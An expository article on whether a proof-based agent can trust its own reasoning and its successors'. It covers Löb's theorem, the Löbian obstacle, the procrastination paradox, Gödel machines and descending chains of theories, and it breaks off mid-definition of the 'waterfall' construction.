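# Can a formal agent soundly trust its own reasoning?

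## Provability, soundness and what self-trust means

In mathematical logic and the theory of artificial agents, the problem of self-trust is whether an agent that acts on proofs can trust reasoning that follows its own methods. That reasoning may come from a machine the agent builds, a rewritten version of its own program, or the same agent an hour later, all of which are called "successors". The agent would like to rely on a successor's conclusions in advance, on the general principle that whatever such reasoning proves is true. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) and Martin Löb's theorem (1955) limit how far a consistent agent can do this.

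Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied these theorems to self-modifying AI in 2013. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes a narrow space for solutions between two failures. In the Löbian obstacle, agents that trust their successors because they trust their own reasoning become inconsistent, while in the procrastination paradox, agents that trust too freely put off a task forever. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), a study of what computability theory permits self-improving programs to do, still lists the problem among its related work.

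### Theories and the provability operator

A theory is a set of axioms and inference rules, and an agent believes exactly what its theory proves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* also requires that an algorithm can decide whether a given statement is an axiom and whether a given step follows the rules. A computer can then check whether a given finite string of symbols is a valid proof.

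The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA). It has a few axioms about zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication, and the principle of induction: if zero has a property, and the next number has it whenever a given number does, then every number has it. The set theory ZFC is far stronger and is enough for all ordinary mathematics.

PA is about numbers, but it can also express facts about proofs. A proof is a finite string, and Gödel found a way to code finite strings as numbers, so that "this string is a valid proof of φ" becomes a numerical property that a computer can test. Prf(n, φ) means "the number n codes a proof of φ", and □φ abbreviates "there is a number n such that Prf(n, φ)". The difference between φ and □φ is important in what follows. The statement φ might concern a robot, while □φ only asserts that a certain kind of number exists. The meaning of the box depends on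 the theory, since ZFC has proofs that PA lacks.

A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. The arithmetical statement of consistency is ¬□⊥, where ⊥ is a falsehood such as 0 = 1. In classical logic a contradiction entails everything, so an inconsistent theory proves every statement in its language. An agent with such a theory could prove that each available action is the best one, so its proofs could not help it choose.

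A theory is sound if all its theorems are true of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, which logicians call the standard model. Every sound theory is consistent, because no contradiction is true, but some consistent theories are not sound. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* uses a famous example in its exercises, the theory W, which is PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent" (□⊥, where □ means provability in PA).

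W is consistent if PA is. If W proved a contradiction, PA would refute the added axiom and so prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. But W is not sound, because the added axiom, that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of PA, is false.

W can prove a false statement and still be consistent. For each particular number, W proves by calculation that the number does not code a proof of 0 = 1, but it also proves that some number does. Deriving a contradiction from these theorems would require going through infinitely many cases, and a proof has only finitely many lines.

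There are even mathematical structures in which all of W's axioms hold. These nonstandard models contain the ordinary numbers plus extra elements larger than all of them, and the whole model still satisfies the axioms of PA. In the model, one of the extra elements serves as the code for a proof of 0 = 1. Nobody could write that "proof" down, because it would have infinitely many steps.

Any proof in PA is also a proof in W, so W also proves that W itself is inconsistent, even though it is consistent. An agent using W would wrongly conclude that its own reasoning was inconsistent.

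### "Never" and "at some time"

A consistent theory can thus have false theorems, but only of certain kinds. The logical form of the statement makes the difference.

A Π1 statement has the form "every number passes this checkable test". For example, if a program determines all the movements of a machine in a room, "the machine never leaves the room" is Π1, because it means that for every time step t, running the program for t steps shows the machine inside. A Σ1 statement has the form "some number passes this checkable test", as in "the machine presses the button at some time". The negation of a Π1 statement is Σ1, and vice versa. Every statement □φ is Σ1, because it means that φ has a proof, so the consistency statement ¬□⊥ is Π1.

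PA can prove every true Σ1 statement. If the machine eventually presses the button, a proof can name the time step at which it does so and calculate what happens at that step. PA can likewise refute any false Π1 statement by calculating a counterexample. A consistent theory containing PA therefore never proves a false Π1 statement. If the theory proved "the machine never leaves the room" when the machine leaves at step 4,000, it would be inconsistent, because it would also prove by calculation that the machine is outside at step 4,000.

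Σ1 statements have no similar guarantee. If the machine never presses the button, the theory can refute "it presses the button at step t" for every t and still prove that the machine presses it at some time. W does this for a machine that searches through all proofs in PA and presses the button as soon as it finds a contradiction. W proves that this machine will press the button, although it never does.

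So a consistent agent is right whenever it proves that something bad never happens, provided the badness can be checked step by step, but it can still be wrong when it proves that something good will eventually happen. The missing requirement is called 1-consistency, which the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry describes, in terms of truth, as proving no false Σ1 statement. The procrastination paradox depends on this gap between consistency and 1-consistency.

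### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if a theory T is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, then T does not prove ¬□⊥, where □ stands for provability in T. PA and ZFC both meet these conditions.

ZFC, a stronger theory than PA, proves that PA is consistent, so the second incompleteness theorem does not put PA's consistency beyond all proof. A theory's proof of its own consistency would be weak evidence anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including that one. Adding "T is consistent" to a theory T as an axiom produces a larger theory that proves T's consistency but, if consistent, cannot prove its own. Adding a further axiom that the larger theory is consistent leads to the same problem.

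Löb's theorem came out of a puzzle that Leon Henkin posed in 1952. Gödel had worked with a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, which turns out to be true and unprovable. Henkin asked about a sentence H equivalent to its own provability. Is H provable or not? Löb answered with something much more general:

*If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.*

This settles Henkin's question. T proves □H → H by the way H was built, so T proves H. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* points out that every theorem of PA is true of the numbers, so every statement of the form □φ → φ ("if φ is provable, then φ") is true when the box stands for provability in PA. Surprisingly, PA proves such a statement only in the trivial case where it already proves φ.

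The proof needs three facts about the box. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays set out conditions of this kind in 1939, and Löb simplified them.

- **P1.** If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- **P2.** T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- **P3.** T proves □A → □□A.

P1 holds because T can verify any proof of A by calculation. P2 holds because joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A and adding B as the last line gives a proof of B. P3 is P1 formalized inside T, and proving it in full takes about a dozen tedious pages.

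The other ingredient is a self-referential sentence. Gödel's method for constructing one is now called the diagonal lemma. For any property of sentences that can be expressed in arithmetic, it gives a sentence S such that T proves S equivalent to the statement that S has the property. Here the property is "if this sentence is provable, then φ", so the lemma gives a sentence L such that T proves L ↔ (□L → φ).

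The trick in Löb's proof is easiest to see in a joke argument for Santa Claus, which *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* sets beside the proof. Let S be the sentence "If this sentence is true, Santa Claus is real." Suppose S is true. Then the conditional holds and so does its "if" part, so Santa Claus is real. We have now shown that if S is true, Santa Claus is real. That is S itself, so S is true and Santa Claus is real. This is Curry's paradox. It does not arise in PA because PA cannot define truth for its own sentences. But PA can define provability, and Löb's proof uses the same argument with "provable" in place of "true".

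Assume that T proves □φ → φ. Then T proves each of the following lines.

1. L ↔ (□L → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. L → (□L → φ), from line 1.
3. □(L → (□L → φ)), from line 2 by P1.
4. □L → □(□L → φ), from line 3 by P2.
5. □L → (□□L → □φ), from line 4 by P2.
6. □L → □□L, by P3.
7. □L → □φ, from lines 5 and 6.
8. □φ → φ, the assumption.
9. □L → φ, from lines 7 and 8.
10. L, from lines 1 and 9, since line 9 is the right-hand side of line 1.
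11. □L, from line 10 by P1.
12. φ, from lines 9 and 11.

Lines 1 to 7 do not use the assumption. They prove in T that a proof of L would yield a proof of φ. The argument would ordinarily stop there, because T cannot in general infer φ from the provability of φ. Only line 8 uses the assumption, which allows that inference. The remaining lines follow the Santa Claus argument to its conclusion.

Gödel's second theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem where φ is ⊥. The consistency statement ¬□⊥ is logically equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, so a theory that proves its own consistency proves ⊥.

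### Self-trust as the reflection schema

The reflection schema consists of the statements □φ → φ ("if the theory proves φ, then φ"), one for each sentence φ. It is the natural way to formalize trust in a theory. An agent fully trusts itself when it believes every instance of the schema, with □ meaning provability in its own theory.

By Löb's theorem, if T proves □φ → φ for every φ, then it proves every φ, including 0 = 1. Only an inconsistent agent can therefore have full self-trust in this form. An agent can safely hold the schema for some other theory. For example, if PA is sound, then PA together with the reflection schema for PA is also sound. But that schema covers only the theorems of PA, and the agent now acts on new theorems that only the stronger theory proves.

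The restriction is odder than it sounds, because an agent can accept every proof it is shown and still be unable to assert that whatever it proves is true. Take a sentence φ and a particular number n, offered as the code of a proof of φ. If n does code a proof of φ, the agent can follow the same steps and prove φ itself, and if it doesn't, the agent can show this by calculation. Either way, T proves Prf(n, φ) → φ, and this holds for every ordinary number n. But unless T already proves φ, it cannot prove the single statement "for every n, if n codes a proof of φ, then φ", which is just □φ → φ. The theory W shows the same gap between infinitely many instances and the general claim.

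*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that the problem extends beyond arithmetic to the standard logics of knowledge and belief that economists, computer scientists and philosophers use to model rational agents. The usual logics of knowledge contain the principle "if the agent knows φ, then φ", which has the same form as the reflection schema. The usual logic of belief drops that principle and requires only that beliefs be consistent, but an agent that believes its own beliefs are consistent comes into conflict with Gödel's second theorem. The paper derives a contradiction in both cases when the language contains self-referential sentences, and proposes two weaker logics as replacements. Without such sentences the usual logics are consistent, so the result affects models of agents that reason about their own reasoning but not simpler uses.

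### Why an agent would need general trust

These difficulties arise when an agent must approve its successor before seeing the successor's proofs. An agent that could check each proof as it arrived could accept them one by one.

IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, points out that anyone who could predict Deep Blue's exact moves could play at least as well by making them. Deep Blue's programmers did not play chess at that level, so they could not have known its moves in advance. But they knew how it searched the tree of possible games, and from that they concluded, with good reason, that it would try to win and would be good at it.

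Yudkowsky and Herreshoff turned this into a requirement on formal models and called it the Vingean principle, after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is to foresee what a mind smarter than one's own will do. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that if a parent agent could check what its successor would do in every situation, it would already know the successor's choices, and the successor would be no smarter than the parent. A theory of successors should therefore not assume that the parent has this foresight.

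Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses a thought experiment to argue that you can be surer of a game's result than of the moves that produce it. Suppose you write down your probabilities for Deep Blue's next move, and a second player, RandomBlue, picks its move at random according to those probabilities. You then have the same expectations about both players' next move, but very different expectations about whether they will win. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you suspect that it has seen something you missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Your beliefs about Deep Blue therefore include something about how it chooses moves, which the move probabilities leave out.

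A reader commenting on the Vinge's Principle entry objects that a person with pen and paper could carry out all of Deep Blue's computations and so predict every move. This is true, but the principle concerns agents with limited time. That limit is reasonable, because an agent that had to run its successor's entire computation before switching it on would gain nothing by building it. The principle also doesn't apply in very simple domains, such as a small closed game where the best play is already known.

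The requirement also applies beyond building new machines. In *Vingean reflection*, Yudkowsky applies it to a chess player deciding whether to think for another minute. The player cannot know in advance what it will think, or it would not need the minute, but it has to expect the extra thinking to help.

Suppose the successor acts only when it has a proof, in the parent's own theory, that the action is safe. The parent can then establish □(a is safe) for every action a the successor takes, but it wants to conclude that every such action is safe. If it knew which actions were coming, it could go through the proofs individually. Under the Vingean principle it doesn't know them, and in Yudkowsky's formulation the successor's actions may appear only inside quantifiers, as in "for every action it takes". So the parent needs to pass from □(a is safe) to "a is safe" for actions it has never considered.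 That step is the reflection schema for its own theory. Soares and Fallenstein describe the reasoning one would like to permit: the successor reasons as I do, my reasoning is sound, so its reasoning is sound. But a consistent agent cannot have the premise "my reasoning is sound" in full.

No practical system decides everything by formal proof. In *New report*, its announcement of a 2015 paper by Fallenstein and Soares, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) says real agents are unlikely to act on proofs alone, but defends proofs as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available. The obvious alternative, an agent that maximizes expected utility, is a poor model here because the standard theory assumes the agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, including, for example, which moves Deep Blue will make. Soares and Fallenstein also report that many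 of the same obstacles reappear in early attempts at logics with probabilities, so giving up certainty does not by itself solve the problem.

An agent design can fail in three ways, and each needs its own test. First, the agent may be inconsistent, in which case its proofs support every action equally. Second, its beliefs may be consistent but false. An agent that reasoned in the theory W, for example, would never contradict itself, but it would wait forever for a machine to press a button. Third, the agent may choose badly even if its beliefs are true. An agent that reasons in PA believes only true things about numbers, but it may still reject a plainly safe successor because the proof it demands does not exist.

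## An agent that must prove its successor safe

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a simple agent that has this problem. The "suggester-verifier" agent has a cautious default plan and a clever component that it does not trust. It departs from the default only when it has a proof that doing so will not make things worse.

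### The suggester-verifier agent

The agent makes one observation, o, and picks one action, a, from a finite list. An action covers everything the agent does at that step, including what program it leaves running afterwards. Rewriting its own code and leaving it unchanged are therefore both actions, just as moving a robot arm is. EU(o, a) is the expected utility of taking action a after observing o. The agent only needs a definition of this number that it can reason about in its theory T, and never has to calculate it.

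The fallback policy gives a default action for every observation. "Do nothing" is a natural choice, because it is unlikely to destroy the world. The suggester is an algorithm that tries to improve on the default. It returns either an error or an action a together with a formal proof in T of

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback action).

This inequality is called the target theorem. The agent checks the proof and takes action a if the proof is valid. Otherwise it takes the fallback action.

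If T is sound, this design is safe, because the agent never does worse in expectation than its fallback, however bad the suggester is. If the agent takes the fallback action, it does exactly as well as the fallback. If it takes some other action, T proves that the action is at least as good, which is true if T is sound. The person making this argument can assume that T is sound because they are reasoning from outside the agent.

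Suppose action a replaces the agent with a successor of the same design, which has its own suggester, fallback policy and theory T′. The parent needs a proof in T that this rewrite is at least as good as the parent's own fallback action. Fallenstein and Soares build the proof as follows.

1. The expected utility of a is an average over everything the successor might observe next, counting in each case the utility of what the successor then does. (One term covers the possibility that the successor never gets to observe and act normally, say because something has damaged its hardware.)
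2. If the successor always took its own fallback action, this average would be at least as high as the utility of the parent's fallback action.
3. After every observation, either T′ proves that the successor's action is at least as good as the successor's fallback action, or the successor takes the fallback action.
4. **If T′ proves such a comparison, the comparison is true.**
5. So the successor's action is always at least as good as its fallback action, by lines 3 and 4.
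6. So a is at least as good as the parent's fallback action, by lines 1, 2 and 5.

Line 6 is the target theorem. Lines 1 and 2 are assumptions about the world, and T can prove line 3 from the successor's program. Line 4 is the step that needs trust. It follows from the reflection schema for T′, in a slightly stronger form with a variable: for every number n, if T′ proves φ(n), then φ(n). The safety argument for the original agent also relied on soundness, but a human could believe that without proof, whereas here T has to prove it.

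### Parent and successor with the same theory

An agent that makes a small change to its code would normally want to go on reasoning as before, so the obvious choice is T′ = T. One can write down a theory that extends ZFC and contains the reflection schema for itself, but by Löb's theorem that theory is inconsistent.

The inconsistency would ruin the agent's decisions. The theory would prove every comparison covered by line 4, and so prove that every action, after every observation, is at least as good as the successor's fallback action. Fallenstein and Soares point out that this makes the fallback policy the worst possible policy, whatever it is.

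If parent and successor both use plain ZFC, which mathematicians generally believe to be consistent, line 4 is not available, so the proof stops at line 3. The parent knows that its successor will depart from the fallback only when it has a proof, but cannot conclude that the successor's actions will be good. Because of this problem, called the Löbian obstacle, the parent rejects the rewrite even if it is obviously harmless.

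To illustrate the obstacle, suppose that a successor can write numbers into two registers. It scores 20 if the numbers add up to 8 and multiply to 12, 0 if it leaves the registers alone, and −1000 if it writes anything else. The successor writes a pair of numbers only if it has a proof that the pair scores at least 0, and otherwise falls back on leaving the registers alone. It therefore looks certain to score either 20 or 0.

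The parent can't prove this. It can calculate that 3 and 5 would score −1000, because their product is 15, but it can't rule out that T also contains a proof that they score at least 0. If it did, T would be inconsistent, and a suggester could find this proof and give it to the successor. The successor would verify the proof, write 3 and 5, and lose 1000. So if T could prove that the successor is safe with any suggester, T could also prove its own consistency, which no consistent theory of this strength can do.

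The parent could solve the puzzle itself (the numbers are 2 and 6) and build a machine that writes the answer. With a harder puzzle it could not do that, and the successor would be worth building because the parent didn't know the answer.

The parent lacks only the belief that T never proves a wrong answer to a multiplication problem. It doesn't need to believe anything about infinity or the distant future. Every consistent theory containing basic arithmetic avoids such wrong answers, but T can't prove that T does.

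### A ladder of theories

The simplest repair is to give the successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the reflection schema for Tₙ. An agent that reasons in T₇ can prove line 4 for a successor that reasons in T₆, so the derivation succeeds.

Fallenstein and Soares note that all these theories are consistent if there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that ZFC cannot prove it exists. Set theorists usually make the same assumption to show that ZFC is consistent. So the agent is consistent, and there is no reason to think it believes anything false. But an agent that starts at level 7 can justify only seven rewrites this way, because the seventh leaves it at T₀. It also can't prove this way that it is safe to stay exactly as it is, because its unchanged future self would reason in T₇, and T₇ does not prove that T₇ is reliable.

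Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented a reflection principle in the theorem prover HOL4. HOL stands for higher-order logic, and the principle connects theorems about a copy of HOL, described inside the prover, with the prover's own statements. Proving the copy sound requires an assumption that HOL does not supply, which they reduced to a standard large-cardinal axiom. As with the ladder, the outer theory must be stronger than the theory it proves sound.

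An agent could start at an infinite level. The ordinals extend the counting numbers, so after 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, and then ω+1. A theory at level ω could combine all the finite levels, so an agent at that level could approve a successor at any finite level, such as one million. But it has to pick one, and after that it has only that many rewrites left. An agent at level ω+1 could first approve a successor at level ω and leave the choice to it, which adds one rewrite and some flexibility.

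Higher ordinals allow more elaborate postponements, but an agent that moves to a lower level with every rewrite will still run out of levels eventually. This is because ordinals are well-founded, which means that every descending sequence of them is finite.

With each step down, the agent also loses the ability to prove some theorems. Goodstein sequences give an example if the ladder starts from PA instead of ZFC. A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way, so that 4 becomes 2². To get the next term, we replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. We then write the result in powers of 3, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1 again, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it goes 4, 26, 41, 60, 83 and keeps rising for an astronomically long time.

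Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every one of these sequences eventually reaches 0. Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove this. PA can prove it for each starting number separately, and can prove that such a proof exists for every starting number. But it cannot go from "PA proves this for every n" to "this holds for every n". The reflection schema for PA adds that step, so level 1 of the ladder proves Goodstein's theorem.

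Suppose a machine will receive some number, run the Goodstein sequence from it, and open a valve when the sequence reaches 0. An agent at level 1 can prove in advance that the valve will eventually open, whatever the number is. Its successor at level 0 can prove this only after it learns which number the machine received. The agent has made itself worse at mathematics in order to approve its successor, even though it is supposed to be improving itself.

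### Gödel machines

The Gödel machine, the best-known design for a self-improving agent that relies on proofs, predates this work. Schmidhuber (2009) describes it in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*. The machine starts with any ordinary problem-solving program and runs a proof searcher alongside it. Its axioms describe its hardware, initial software, environment and utility function. The searcher looks for a replacement program and a proof that switching to it now has higher utility than continuing with the present software. When it finds both, the machine switches, and the new program may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

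Schmidhuber proves that every such switch is globally optimal in the sense that switching now is better than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative later. This is because continuing with the present software includes the option of switching to any replacement it might find later, so a program that provably beats continuing also beats waiting for any of those replacements.

The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent. This is enough when a finite calculation can settle which option has higher utility, because a consistent theory can't prove a wrong answer to such a calculation. But a consistent theory can prove false statements about what will eventually happen, so for claims about an unbounded future the theorem must assume that the axioms are sound. In both cases, the reader of the theorem has to make the assumption, and the machine can't prove it for itself.

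Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine has to ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove. He argues that this should not worry us, because humans cannot do much without a proof either. But the Löbian obstacle is more damaging than this suggests, because the machine has to ignore ordinary improvements as well as pathological cases, including many that humans accept without hesitation.

Fallenstein and Soares treat the Gödel machine as a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to remain a suggester-verifier agent with the same kind of fallback, and so on. If another Gödel machine uses the same theory, the verifier cannot prove that theory consistent. The machine could therefore switch only to machines with weaker theories, as on the ladder.

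The fallback also makes it hard to justify any switch, because the machine has to prove that the new program is better than continuing as it is. If it continues, it will still use the theory T, and T can't rule out that T is inconsistent. If T is inconsistent, the machine might accept any plan, even the best possible one, should its search happen to find a proof that exploits the inconsistency. Since the machine can't rule this out, it can't prove that a new program would do strictly better than the old one.

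Schmidhuber also gives a relaxed version of the target theorem, in which the new program only has to be at least as good as the old one. This helps only to a limited extent, because if the old program might behave optimally by accident, the machine can prove the new one at least as good only by proving it optimal or by comparing the two programs without relying on either one's proofs.

Schmidhuber's example of an easy case is doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher, which he expects to be provably worth the small effort of making the change. This is harder to prove than it looks, because the machine would need some reason to trust its later proofs. A faster searcher is valuable if it leads to good switches, but if T were inconsistent, it might just reach a disastrous switch sooner.

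Some switches avoid both difficulties. In another of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine can earn the maximum reward by repeatedly pressing a lever, but its current program is in the middle of a long set-up phase that earns nothing. The machine can prove that a simple lever-pressing program does better, because that program's behaviour is completely predictable and every delay loses reward. So Gödel machines can justify switching to programs whose behaviour they can predict, but they have trouble with successors that will continue to do their own reasoning.

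The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), a coding agent that rewrites its own code, avoids the issue by replacing proofs with tests.

### Proofs checked from outside

Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, returns to proofs for practical reasons. "Reflection" here means a program's ability to inspect and change itself, including the interpreter that runs it. Programming-language researchers built such systems in the 1980s and found them almost impossible to reason about. Amin argues that they are worth revisiting because proof checkers have become practical and language models can now write both a modification and its proof. Nobody has to trust the language model, since a small checker (the "gate") checks every proof and rejects any modification without a valid one.

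Her main example is a tower of interpreters, in which each level runs the level below. One modification lets a program use a number as a function, so that (2 3 4), previously an error, multiplies the numbers and gives 24. The gate accepts this modification because it comes with a proof that programs that already worked will still give the same results. A modification that doubles every numerical result has no such proof, so the gate rejects it. A gate's rules can also change, but only through the gate one level up.

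Lean, a widely used proof assistant, checks these proofs in its own logic, and its kernel is outside the tower. No level of the tower approves changes to the kernel, so the question of whether Lean should trust itself never arises. Amin describes the limit in much the same way in the code notes for *lean-grey*, a formal version of the tower, where a level can verify modifications to the level below it but not to itself. The notes list turning this limit into a theorem as work still to be done.

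A Lean proof shows that if every rule available to the gates is sound, no program running in the tower can break old behaviour, however many levels it modifies. The condition is also necessary, because with a rule that accepts everything, a program can install a modification that makes basic operations return 0.

A companion program, *climber*, moves to a stronger theory instead of a weaker one. It begins with a tiny theory of "if... then..." statements and adds the reflection schema for that theory, using a proof in Lean that the theory is sound. The enlarged theory proves that the original one is consistent, which the original theory cannot do. This step works, but it is very simple. The original theory has no rules for reasoning about provability, so it cannot prove its own consistency for a much simpler reason than Gödel's theorem. The grounds for trusting the enlarged theory again come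 from Lean, which is far stronger than either theory.

This is a sensible way to build a system that people want to keep under control, since people choose the checker and the system can't replace it. But it doesn't help an agent that must judge a successor as capable as itself, because the agent has no stronger theory to use.

### Does the agent need this proof at all?

A common objection is that a conditional guarantee should be enough. The agent can't prove that it is reliable, but it can prove "if I am reliable, then so is my successor", and humans seem to get by on something similar.

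The conditional is true, and trivially so if parent and successor use the same theory. But to decide whether to build the successor, the parent needs to prove the conclusion without the condition. Adding an axiom that the parent's own reasoning is consistent, including reasoning that uses the new axiom, doesn't work, because it follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem that the resulting theory is inconsistent.

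A more careful proposal leaves the theory T unchanged but changes the rule for acting, so that the agent takes an action if T proves "if T is consistent, this action is good". This does not produce an inconsistency. But proving that conditional in T is equivalent to proving "this action is good" in the larger theory T⁺, which is T plus the axiom that T is consistent. The agent is therefore in effect acting on the theorems of T⁺.

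In the register example, this agent could approve a successor that follows the old rule, because T⁺ proves that the weaker theory T is consistent. But a successor that follows the new rule would, like its parent, act on theorems of T⁺, so the parent would have to prove that T⁺ is consistent before approving it. Changing the rule again would raise the same obstacle one level higher.

In *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, Rogers makes the more radical objection that Löb's theorem is correct but creates no obstacle. A logic L consists of symbols and rules for manipulating them, and it can be right or wrong about the world only under an interpretation that connects the symbols to things. A chess program that doesn't know about castling will reach false conclusions about some games even if its logic is flawless. So no agent can prove from within its logic that its reasoning fits the world. Rogers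 compares this to Hume's problem of induction, the lack of any purely logical basis for expecting our inferences to hold. Every agent that acts on its reasoning already believes, outside L, that L is sound under its interpretation. That belief also covers other agents' proofs in L, so the agent can let others prove things and accept the results.

Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, replied that this only creates a new system, L′, which is L plus the belief that L is sound. An agent with L′ can trust agents that use L, but not agents that, like itself, also believe L is sound. Rogers answered that the parent doesn't need to trust L′, because the successor acts only on proofs in L, whatever else it believes. Demski still wanted to know what the agent would do differently, since the essay proposes no new agent design and leaves the original mathematics unchanged.

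The disagreement is about what the parent must do before it builds the successor. Rogers is right about proofs that have already arrived, since the suggester-verifier agent accepts those from anyone, even a suggester it doesn't trust at all. But building a successor is itself an action, and the parent has to take it before the successor has proved anything. If the parent, like the successor, may act only on proofs in L, it needs a proof in L that building the successor is safe, which it can't have. If the parent may also act on its belief that L is sound, it is using L′, and it can approve only successors more restricted than itself. Demski later conceded that he had insisted too rigidly on a definition of trust that makes the obstacle unavoidable, but this dilemma doesn't depend on that definition.

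Designers could avoid this problem by letting the agent build any machine that follows the same rules, without requiring a proof. Humans treat their own future reasoning in roughly this way. But every successor would inherit this permission, so each could comply with its rules by building another, and none would ever have to do the job it was built for.

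## An agent that leaves its task to its successors for ever

In the simplest case of this failure, an agent wants someone to press a button at some time and doesn't care when. At every time step it can press the button or wait. If it waits, its code stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step. Nobody else is there to press the button, so the agent should press it.

Fallenstein and Soares describe how an agent that trusts itself can put off pressing the button forever. It reasons, "If I wait, then at the next step I will either press the button or wait again. But I only wait when I have found an argument that someone will press it later, and my arguments are reliable. So someone will press the button in either case, and I can wait." At the next step nothing has changed, so the agent reasons the same way and waits again, and nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares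 call this the procrastination paradox.

### The button and the suggester-verifier agent

The suggester-verifier agent can carry out this reasoning formally. It has one possible observation and two actions, press and wait, with press as the fallback. EU(press) is 1, and EU(wait) is the expected utility of whatever the agent does at the next step. The agent may wait only if it has a proof of the target theorem, EU(wait) ≥ EU(press), which here means EU(wait) ≥ 1. Suppose its theory T contains the reflection schema for T itself. Then T proves the following.

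1. If the next agent presses, EU(wait) = 1.
2. If the next agent waits, it has checked a proof in T that EU(wait) ≥ 1.
3. If T proves that EU(wait) ≥ 1, then EU(wait) ≥ 1, by the reflection schema.
4. So EU(wait) ≥ 1.

This T is inconsistent, as the previous section explained, but the derivation doesn't use a contradiction. A designer would want an agent to use every one of its steps when approving a harmless successor. This is why Fallenstein and Soares think the problem is not limited to formal proofs. The informal argument needs only enough trust in the successor's reasoning, and a system that uses probabilities instead of proofs turned out to have almost the same problem.

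The argument goes wrong because, if the next agent waits too, the definition of EU(wait) reduces to EU(wait) = EU(wait), which is true whatever value EU(wait) has. A reader's comment on the Alignment Forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* compares the argument to a recursion with no base case. A recursive program solves a problem by calling itself on another problem, and this works only if it eventually reaches a problem it can solve directly. Here each agent's confidence comes only from the next agent's.

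An agent that uses plain ZFC does better. ZFC does not contain the reflection schema for itself, so the derivation stops before line 3 and the agent takes its fallback action and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as the solution to the procrastination paradox in ZFC. The same lack of self-trust that made the agent reject harmless rewrites makes it press the button here, so removing the obstacle risks bringing the paradox back.

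If ZFC is consistent, the suggester cannot find any other proof that waiting is fine. If the agent accepted such a proof, it would wait, and ZFC could prove this by running the agent's program. All the later agents run the same program on the same observation, so ZFC could also prove that they all wait and that nobody ever presses the button. It would then prove both that waiting is worth 0 and that waiting is worth at least 1. The ZFC agent therefore takes its default action, which is to press, without any special insight into the problem.

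This argument works for any consistent theory that describes the agent correctly. An agent that keeps the same theory for ever can therefore procrastinate for ever only if that theory is inconsistent. A consistent agent that procrastinates for ever must have successors whose theories differ.

On the ladder of theories from the previous section, each successor reasons in a weaker theory, and the agents procrastinate only for a while. The agent that reasons in T₇ trusts T₆, so it can prove that waiting is fine, and it waits. The agents at T₆ down to T₁ do the same. The agent at T₀ has only ZFC and no successor with a weaker theory to hand the task to, so it presses the button. The agent at T₇ had proved that someone would press the button later, and it was right because the line of agents was finite.

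### An endless chain of theories

The ladder eventually runs out. The obvious remedy is a ladder with no bottom, in which T₀ trusts T₁, T₁ trusts T₂, and so on without end. (The numbering is now reversed, so a higher number means a weaker theory.) No theory in the chain would have to trust itself, so Löb's theorem does not rule it out directly. Łełyk and Walsh (2025) explain in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* that Gödel's second theorem forbids circles, where T₀ proves T₁ consistent, T₁ proves T₂ consistent, and so on until the last theory proves T₀ consistent, but does not forbid every endless chain.

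The naive way to build such a chain, letting each Tₙ be PA plus the reflection schema for Tₙ₊₁, produces only inconsistent theories. The definition has no base case, since each theory refers to the next one, but the diagonal lemma provides a formula that satisfies it.

To see why, let A be the statement "every theory in the chain is inconsistent", and suppose that PA proves A. Every Tₙ contains PA, so Tₙ also proves A, and in particular that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent. But Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, because the reflection schema for Tₙ₊₁ includes the statement "if Tₙ₊₁ proves ⊥, then ⊥". So Tₙ is inconsistent for every n, which means that A is true.

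PA can carry out this argument, so PA proves "if PA proves A, then A". By Löb's theorem, PA proves A. The theorems of PA are true, so every theory in the chain is inconsistent.

The argument needs only that PA can prove, for all n at once, that Tₙ proves the consistency of Tₙ₊₁. Łełyk and Walsh credit Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay with the general result that if a program can list the theories in a chain, and PA can prove that each theory proves the consistency of the next, then the theories can't all be consistent. So if the theories in such a list are all consistent and each does prove the consistency of the next, PA can't prove that they all do.

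### The waterfall

Herreshoff found a chain like this, nicknamed the "waterfall", which he and Yudkowsky presented in their 2013 work on self-modifying AI. It attaches a condition to each theory's trust. Let ψ(n) be the statement "n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF", where ZF is ZFC without the axiom of choice. Then Tₙ is PA plus, for every φ, the axiom

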